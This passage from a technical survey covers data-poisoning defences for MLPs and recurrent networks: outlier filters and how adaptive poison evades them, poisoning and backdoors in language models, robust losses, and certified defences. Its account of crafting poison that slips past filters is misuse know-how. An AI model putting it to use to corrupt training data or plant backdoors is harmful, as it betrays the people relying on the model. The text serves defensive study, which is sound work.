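| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

Sever removed only 12% of the damage TGDA did to the MLP, or about 18 errors in 10,000 test images, and the loss filter removed less than 1%. Lu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Sever is potentially a good defence against TGDA.

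TGDA was not designed to evade any of these filters, but its poison apparently resembled ordinary digits closely enough to do so. An attack adapted to Sever would probably do better still, but Lu and colleagues did not try one, nor did they test the sphere, slab or nearest-neighbour filters. Some stronger attacks on MLPs may be easier to filter. At 3% poison, Gradient Canceling did nearly half of its damage through pixel values outside the normal range, which a simple range check would catch.

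MLPs that predict a number instead of a class have the same weakness. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, gave the attacker an adjustable balance between damage and stealth:

$$\alpha\,L_{val}-(1-\alpha)\,R$$

Here $L_{val}$ is the model's error on clean validation data and $R$ measures how conspicuous the poison is. With $\alpha=1$ the attacker cares only about damage, and with $\alpha=0.1$ almost only about stealth. The attacker knew the data and the model but not the filter.

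The experiments used linear models on four data sets and feed-forward networks on two of these, loan interest rates and heart disease. One of the defences was TRIM, which fits a model to part of the data, keeps the examples with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats until the selection stops changing (*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, 2020).

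Most of the defences left the model worse against stealthy poison than no defence would have, and they generally did worse on the networks than on the linear models. TRIM relies on poison having larger errors than clean data. Once there is enough poison, the model fits it so well that the clean examples have the larger errors, and TRIM deletes them instead. In an artificial example, this began at about 24% poison, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points.

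Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, which deletes points that lie outside a range based on the uncertainty of a Bayesian linear model. It does not require an estimate of how much of the data is poisoned. BayesClean did better than most of the other defences when more than 20–30% of the data were poisoned, but in some tests on networks it was still worse than no defence.

### Recent tests with adaptive attackers

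Most of the recent tests with adaptive attackers use large pretrained models. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for paired image-text training data. The attackers in its tests knew the filter and adjusted three attacks to evade it. Filtering still cut the success rate of two of them to 9% or less. For the third, the share of poison that the filter caught fell from 100% to 12.67%. Adapting the poison did not weaken this attack, which succeeded 33.9% of the time on models trained without the filter, compared with 26.5% for the original.

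*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests a filter on models that summarise text, with 10% of the training data poisoned. The filter looks for examples with unusual influence on the model. The share of poisoned examples it caught fell from 90.4% to 73.8% when the attacker spread the poison evenly from low influence to high. A separate check of the finished models still identified every poisoned model.

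In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a stronger attack on language models. It survived 11 ways of cleaning the data, including having another model paraphrase every example. They found that even a defender who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison cannot filter it out, and they recommend auditing models after training.

Loss filters can fail on language models. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), the poison trained a model to refuse certain requests. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed only 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. This is probably because the model had already learned to refuse requests before the attack, so the poisoned examples did not have unusually high loss. The same problem might not arise in a small network such as an MLP trained from scratch, which has no previously learned behavior.

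Comparable tests of outlier filters on recurrent networks are hard to find. Forecasting creates an extra problem for nearest-neighbour filters, because one run of false readings enters many overlapping training windows. These windows form a tight group without any effort by the attacker. The filter should therefore exclude overlapping windows from each window's neighbours.

### Whether a filter is worth using

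The best argument for filtering is that it takes away the attacker's easiest options. A sphere or a range check needs little computation and stops a handful of extreme points from ruining a model. To pass a filter, attackers need more points, more knowledge of the system or more computing time, and they may have to accept less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' stealthy attacks did less harm to unprotected linear models than their unrestricted attacks did. Many attackers also won't know which filter they face.

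An attacker who knows the filter can often still do most of the damage, and the TGDA results show that some attacks get past filters they were not designed to evade. Deleting data also does harm, especially to rare classes, whose genuine examples may look like outliers, and filters can give the owner false confidence. Koh and colleagues doubt that better outlier detectors would solve the problem, because even a perfect model of what clean data look like cannot stop an attacker from adding plausible points that all shift training in the same direction.

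For an MLP, the evidence supports a range check and a mild sphere filter as routine data cleaning, but not relying on them against a capable attacker. A filter that deletes a large share of the data needs to be tested on the owner's own system before use.

### How to test a filter fairly

A common mistake is to judge a filter by how well it stops an attack designed without the filter in mind. It is also a mistake to adapt the attack to the filter and then measure only how much the filter reduces the adapted attack's damage. The following invented figures are accuracy losses in percentage points.

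| Attack | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| Adapted to the filter | 4.0 | 3.5 |

The filter saves 2.5 points, the difference between the 6.0 points lost to the ordinary attack without the filter and the 3.5 lost to the adapted attack with it. This is the right comparison because an attacker facing no filter would use the ordinary attack, and one who knows the filter would use the adapted one. Comparing figures within a row gives a saving of 5 points in the first row and 0.5 in the second, but it wrongly assumes that the attacker would use the same attack with or without the filter.

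To fill in such a table for an MLP or a recurrent network, the tester can proceed as follows.

1. Fit the filter to the poisoned data, exactly as it will run in practice, unless the owner really has a trusted sample. Fix the share of data to delete in advance, without using the true amount of poison.

2. Give the attacker the filter's code and threshold. After each step of the attack, move any poison that would fail back into the allowed region, or add a penalty for a high suspicion score. For a loss filter, choose a bad model first and require the poison to have a low loss under it.

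3. Refit the filter as the poison changes. In Koh and colleagues' tests, this raised the error on the spam data by only a few points at 3% poison. With 30% poison on the 1s and 7s, it raised the damage from 1.1 to 7.5 points.

4. Try both grouped and scattered poison. Grouped poison passes nearest-neighbour filters, while scattered poison may pass a filter that looks for clusters.

5. Retrain on both the filtered and the unfiltered data, with several random seeds. In the *TraceGuard* tests, results for some adapted attacks varied widely between seeds, and filtering sometimes raised the average success rate.

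6. Run the filter on clean data as well. Count the deletions in each class and compare the result with random deletion, as for label cleaning.

7. Repeat the attack with a wrong guess about the network or its training. If the filter works only when the attacker guesses wrong, report both results and treat the one with the right guess as the measure of security.

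## Limiting the harm of poison that stays in the data

Label checks and filters miss some poison, so the owner also needs a training method that reduces the influence of the remaining bad examples. Some methods come with a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker altered more than a stated number of examples.

### Stopping early and capping the loss

Early stopping limits how many times the network trains on each false label. If training stops after 5 epochs instead of 200, the network trains on each false label 5 times instead of 200. This is why early stopping prevented most of the damage from random label flips to the MLP on MNIST and the LSTM on TREC.

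A different loss function can limit how strongly a false label affects each training step. If the network gives an example's label the probability $p$, cross-entropy pushes that label's score up with a strength of $1-p$. The loss $1-p$ pushes it up with a strength of $p(1-p)$, which is small when the network gives the label a low probability. Generalised cross-entropy, $(1-p^q)/q$ with $0<q<1$, falls between the two, with a strength of $p^q(1-p)$.

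| Probability of the given label | Cross-entropy | Generalised, $q=0.7$ | Loss $1-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

Under cross-entropy, the flipped label in this example influences the gradient as much as 99 correct ones. It has only as much influence as four correct labels under the generalised loss, and as much as one under $1-p$.

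The loss $1-p$ also has a useful property under uniform flips. Its values for the $K$ possible labels always add up to $K-1$, so if a share $\rho$ of labels is wrong, the expected loss for an example of class $y$ is

$$\rho+\Bigl(1-\frac{K\rho}{K-1}\Bigr)(1-p_y)$$

This is the same multiplier that governs the ideal classifier. As long as it is positive, minimising the expected loss on flipped labels also minimises the expected loss on clean labels.

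The network also gives low probability to correct labels on rare or difficult examples, so the loss $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the given label, weakens learning from them. At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every label a probability of about 0.1, and the gradient of this loss is about a tenth of cross-entropy's. Training is therefore slow, and the network may never learn a rare class.

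Both methods work on recurrent classifiers as well as MLPs, since they change only the length of training or the loss at the output. For forecasters, the equivalent step is to replace squared error with absolute error, whose gradient has the same magnitude whatever the size of the error. The forecaster then learns the median of what followed similar inputs instead of the average, so a few extreme false readings hardly affect it. A backdoor would survive, because the planted values are also the median of what follows a rare trigger.

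### Why chosen flips get past the cap

Suppose a two-class network cannot tell 100 inputs apart, and let $p$ now be the probability it gives their true class. If the attacker flips 20 of the labels, the average of the loss $1-p$ is

$$0.8(1-p)+0.2p=0.8-0.6p$$

This is lowest at $p=1$, so the network ignores the false labels. If the attacker flips 60 labels, the average becomes $0.4+0.2p$, which is lowest at $p=0$. The network is then fully confident in the false class, whereas cross-entropy would have left $p$ at 0.4. The capped loss makes the network follow the local majority more firmly, which helps against scattered flips but does harm wherever the attacker has flipped most of the labels.

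Early stopping and methods that treat high-loss labels as suspect can both fail because a network can learn clustered false labels before the true ones, as BadLabel showed.

### Training against simulated flips

Adversarial training puts a simulated attacker inside the training loop. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, built a method of this kind, called FLORAL, on the support vector machine. An SVM classifies an input $x$ by the sign of

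$$\sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, Q(x,x_i)+b,\qquad 0\le\lambda_i\le C$$

where $Q$, the kernel, measures how similar two inputs are, and $y_i$ is 1 or −1. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much training example $i$ counts, and the constant $C$ caps it. Each round of FLORAL has three steps.

1. The simulated attacker lists the examples with the largest weights, since these determine the boundary.
2. The attacker flips a random half of the listed labels. In the experiments, this was between 1% and 25% of the training set.
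3. The SVM takes one gradient step on the changed labels and brings its weights back within their limits. The next round starts again from the labels the owner supplied.

The researchers tested FLORAL on 2,000 artificial points in two interlocking crescents, and on IMDb film reviews. For the reviews, the SVMs used features from RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The neural network in the IMDb rows is RoBERTa itself.

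| Data and labels flipped | Neural network | Ordinary SVM | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescents, none | 96.0% | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Crescents, 10% | 85.5% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Crescents, 20% | 78.7% | 77.1% | 86.5% |
| Crescents, 25% | 64.7% | 71.7% | 76.8% |
| IMDb, none | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| IMDb, 25% | 86.1% | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| IMDb, 40% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 86.4% |

On the crescents, the simulated flips helped a good deal once 20% of the labels were false. On IMDb with 40% of the labels flipped, FLORAL beat RoBERTa by 9.2 points and the ordinary SVM beat RoBERTa by 8.7, so nearly all of the gain came from putting an SVM on top of RoBERTa's features. If RoBERTa learned those features from clean labels, the SVMs had help that a real defender would lack.

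Bal and colleagues acknowledge that FLORAL may work less well against other attacks. They applied it to the last hidden layer of an MLP, and an owner could in principle apply it to the final state of an LSTM. Like label checks, it may work poorly if the layer it uses was trained on the suspicious labels.

### What a certificate promises

Each certificate applies to a single prediction. If the certificate for an email is 14, an attacker who changed 14 or fewer training examples cannot have altered that email's classification. Certified accuracy for $r$ changed examples is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least $r$. These certificates are stricter than the filter-based limit of Steinhardt and colleagues, which covers only the average loss.

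The owner computes certificates on data that may already contain poison. A certificate remains valid if it covers every training set within $r$ changes of the one in use and the attacker made at most $r$ changes, because the clean set is then among those covered. The prediction is then the same as if the model had been trained on clean data, though it may still be wrong.

Certified accuracy is usually calculated as if the attacker could change the training data differently for each test input. A real attacker has to poison the data once for all inputs, so certified accuracy tends to understate a model's overall accuracy under attack.

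### Voting over random labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, classify each input by an imaginary vote. Suppose someone made many copies of the training set, flipped each label in each copy with probability $q$, and trained a classifier on every copy. If the winning class of two would receive a share $p$ of the votes, no attacker can overturn the result by changing $r$ labels as long as

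$$r\le\frac{\log\bigl(4p(1-p)\bigr)}{2(1-2q)\log\bigl(\frac{q}{1-q}\bigr)}$$

The random flips make the clean labels harder to tell apart from the attacker's. With $q=0.4$, a 90% vote certifies a prediction against up to 6 flips by the attacker, and a 99% vote certifies it against up to 19. With $q=0.1$, a 99% vote doesn't certify it against any. However, raising $q$ also makes the classifiers agree less, because they are trained on noisier labels.

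On CIFAR-10 with $q=0.12$, half of the test images were classified correctly and certified against 175 flips. By this formula, certifying against that many flips requires the losing side's share of the vote to be about $10^{-231}$, which is too small to measure by training networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use a linear classifier fitted by least squares. Its score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote mathematically without sampling any labels.

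The method applies only to a linear layer on features learned without the attacker's labels, so it does not cover an MLP that learns its hidden layers from those labels. The IMDb test used averages of pretrained word vectors, and clean accuracy was only about 79%.

The protection can still be substantial. On 1,800 training images of dogs and fish, an attacker needed at most 23 label flips to change an undefended network's prediction on more than 99% of test images. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of the test images.

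### One network for each part of the data

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into $k$ parts that share no examples, train a separate network on each, and predict the class with the most votes. An example's assignment to a part must depend only on that example, so an attacker who adds or removes one example changes one part and at most one vote.

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class $c$. Ties go to the class with the lower number. The certificate is

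$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\bigl(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\bigr)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

where $\mathbf 1[c'<c]$ is 1 if the rival class would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 networks split 40 to 10. Each vote that moves to the rival narrows the gap by two, so 15 changes produce a 25–25 tie. If the winner keeps ties, the certificate is 15. If the rival wins them, it is $\lfloor 29/2\rfloor=14$.

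Under the general guarantee, a flipped label counts as two changes, the removal of one example and the insertion of another, so a certificate of 14 or 15 changes covers seven flips. SS-DPA, a variant for label flips, assigns examples to parts by their inputs alone, so one flip affects one vote and the same split covers 14 or 15 flips. It also lets every network use features learned without labels from the whole training set.

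The certificate can never exceed $k/2$, so a strong guarantee needs many parts, which leaves each network with little data. With 3,000 parts of MNIST, each network trained on about 20 images and was right only 49.5% of the time, but together they reached 93.4%. On CIFAR-10, however, going from 50 parts to 1,000 lowered the ensemble's accuracy from 70.2% to 44.5%. When the networks used features learned without labels, the same change lowered accuracy by only about two points.

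*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task needs $n$ clean examples to learn, even the best method can tolerate only about $N/n$ poisoned ones in a training set of $N$. Good features reduce $n$, which would raise this limit. If the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. A later method, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), improves partitioning's guarantee by using each example to train several networks.

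*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not work on a model trained without poison. The owner has to count the votes on the input that contains the trigger.

### Bounds on every parameter

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) certify a single network by tracking every value its parameters could take during training.

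1. Each parameter starts with a lower and an upper bound, both equal to its starting value.
2. For each batch, the program calculates the lowest and highest gradient that each parameter could receive. It allows for any parameters within the current bounds and for the worst $n$ poisoned examples in the batch.
3. The program updates the bounds, where $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ are the lowest and highest gradients:

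$$\theta_L\leftarrow\theta_L-\eta\Delta_U,\qquad \theta_U\leftarrow\theta_U-\eta\Delta_L$$

4. After training, the program bounds each class's score on a test input. If the predicted class's lowest possible score exceeds every other class's highest, no permitted poison can change the prediction.

If attackers can insert examples with arbitrary inputs, training also has to clip each example's gradient. Otherwise a single example could move the parameters without limit.

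The bounds can widen but never narrow, even where real training would bring different starting points together. Suppose the poison adds an uncertainty of $c$ to the gradient, and the parameter's own uncertainty adds $L$ times its current width. After $T$ steps the width is

$$\frac{c}{L}\bigl((1+\eta L)^T-1\bigr)$$

With $\eta L=0.01$, this is $1.7\,c/L$ after 100 steps and about $21{,}000\,c/L$ after 1,000. Useful guarantees therefore often require large batches and short training. Sosnin and colleagues also found that the bounds were looser for wider and deeper MLPs predicting household electricity use, and that guarantees were weaker for problems with more than two classes.

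In one test, they retrained only the dense layer of a convolutional network that separated normal from abnormal eye scans. Half of each batch of 6,000 scans showed a disease the network had not seen before. The certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until about 600 labels in each batch, or 20% of the new disease's scans, could be false. On MNIST, the method beat randomised smoothing only for small numbers of flips and never beat partitioning. But it needs only one network and usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

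This method works poorly for recurrent networks because uncertainty builds up along the sequence as well as over training. If the bounds place an LSTM's forget gate between 0.95 and 0.999, the share of a memory left after 100 time steps could be anywhere from 0.6% to 90%. The bounds might still be useful for an LSTM that reads short sequences and trains for few steps, but this needs testing.

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends the framework to unlearning, which removes an example's effect after training, and to differential privacy. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) avoid the widening by writing the poison, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem, whose solution is the worst possible attack. The method has so far worked only for small linear models. Both the exact method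 and the 2024 bounds apply to one set of starting weights and one order of the data, so retraining with another random seed requires a new certificate.

### Exact answers for very wide networks

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, replace the network with a simpler model that behaves almost identically. When a hidden layer is very wide, training moves each weight only slightly, and the output changes almost linearly with the weights. What the network learns from one example then affects its output on another in proportion to

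$$Q_{ij}=\mathbb E\bigl[\langle\nabla_\theta f(x_i),\nabla_\theta f(x_j)\rangle\bigr]$$

This average over random starting weights is the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the same weight changes would affect both outputs. An infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its output weights gives the same predictions as an SVM that uses $Q$ as its kernel.

SVM training is convex, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. Substituting these for the inner training problem in the attacker's bilevel problem lets a solver find the worst label flips. A real network whose narrowest layer has $w$ units differs from the SVM, with high probability, by at most a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt w$. Before multiplying by the constant, this expression is 0.46 at 100 units and still 0.09 at 10,000, so for an ordinary MLP the result is an approximation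 rather than a proof.

The calculation is slow because it needs three yes-or-no variables per label. The tests used small graphs, such as research papers linked by citations, with 10 or 20 labelled items per class. Most of the models were graph networks, which use the links, but one was an MLP, which ignores them. On one data set with 20 labelled items per class, 22.7% of the MLP's test predictions were correct and no single label flip could change them. When the attacker had to choose one flip for the whole test, about 66% of the MLP's predictions could not change, though some of those were already wrong.

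Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, made the method fast enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10 by choosing a very small cap $C$. If

$$\max_i\sum_j|Q_{ij}|\le\frac1C$$

then every weight $\lambda_i$ equals $C$, whatever the labels are. The SVM becomes a vote in which each training example counts in proportion to its similarity to the test input, and the worst attack is simply to flip the most influential supporters.

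Suppose five examples support the prediction with strengths 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and one opposes it with strength 3. The total is 12. Flipping the strongest supporter lowers the total by 10, to 2, and flipping the next lowers it to −6. One flip can't change the prediction but two can, so the certificate is exactly 1.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also combined this calculation with partitioning. The ordinary partition certificate is calculated as if a single flip could change any network's vote, which is too pessimistic when each network is trained on thousands of labels. If 10 networks split 8 to 2 and the winner keeps ties, the ordinary certificate is 3 flips. If each vote takes at least 50 flips to change, the attacker needs at least 200 flips to change the four votes required, so the certificate rises to at least 199.

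On CIFAR-10, the new method certified a median of 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. These models were strongly regularised, which limits how much a few labels can change them. With weak regularisation, more parts gave better guarantees instead. Levine and Feizi certified higher medians of 392 and 645 flips using different networks, so the new method's advantage is that it needs far fewer networks.

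### The certificates side by side

The table collects results from the papers. "Half" means half of the test inputs, except in the last two rows, where it means half of the inputs the model classified correctly. Losses marked "about" are measured against the ordinary convolutional networks that Lu and colleagues trained on the full datasets, which scored 99.1% on MNIST and 95.0% on CIFAR-10. These losses are approximate because the ensemble and those networks have different architectures.

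| Method | Model | Data | Certified | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | Linear, fixed features | MNIST 1s and 7s | Under 70% of images at 2,000 flips | 94.5%, 4.6 points lost |
| Smoothing | Linear, fixed features | CIFAR-10 | Half at 175 flips | Shown only in a plot |
| Partitioning, 3,000 parts | Convolutional | MNIST | Half at 509 insertions or deletions | 93.4%, about 6 points lost |
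| Partitioning, 50 parts | Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Half at 9 insertions or deletions | 70.2%, about 25 points lost |
| SS-DPA, 3,000 parts | Convolutional, features learned without labels | MNIST | Half at 645 flips | 93.9%, about 5 points lost |
| SS-DPA, 1,000 parts | Linear, features learned without labels | CIFAR-10 | Half at 392 flips | 89.0%, about 6 points lost |
| Parameter bounds | Convolutional, dense layer retrained | Eye scans | Above original accuracy up to about 600 flips per batch | Shown only in a plot |
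| Exact, very wide | MLP | Research papers, 20 labels | 22.7% of papers at 1 flip | Shown only in a plot |
| Exact with 10 parts | Very wide, fully connected, no activation function | CIFAR-10 | Half at 219 flips | Shown only in a plot |
| Exact with 12 parts | Very wide, convolutional | MNIST | Half at 356 flips | Shown only in a plot |

No experiment in the table used a recurrent network. The very wide CIFAR-10 model had no activation function and took as input features learned without labels, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary MLPs.

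### Applying them to an MLP or a recurrent network

Partitioning is the most practical certificate for both kinds of network, because its proof makes no assumptions about how they work internally. Training must produce the same network every time from the same part of the data, so the owner has to fix the random seed and sort the examples first. Training all 3,000 MNIST networks would take about 13.5 hours on one graphics card, and many can be trained in parallel.

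The amount of data is a greater obstacle. Splitting 10,000 film reviews among 50 LSTMs leaves each with 200, probably too few to learn from without pretrained word vectors or a sentence encoder. Even with a unanimous vote, the certificate would cover at most 25 changes, while Dai and Chen's weakest backdoor used 50 poisoned reviews. Before adopting this approach, an owner can train ensembles of 10, 50 and 200 networks and compare their clean accuracy and certificates on held-out data.

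If the owner knows who supplied each example, they can make the guarantee more useful by assigning all of a contributor's examples to the same part. Each malicious contributor can then change only one vote, however many examples they supply, so 14 of them cannot overturn a 40–10 vote. However, an attacker with 20 accounts still counts as 20 contributors, and grouping examples by contributor may produce parts that differ in size and subject.

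For a forecaster, the owner must split the series into blocks of time before cutting it into windows, so that each false reading affects only one block. The owner trains a separate network on each block, and the ensemble predicts the median of their forecasts. With 51 networks, the median is the 26th forecast in order of size. If false readings fall in at most five blocks, the median that clean data would have given lies between the 21st and 31st forecasts. The operator can judge from the width of that range how much the false readings could have moved the forecast.
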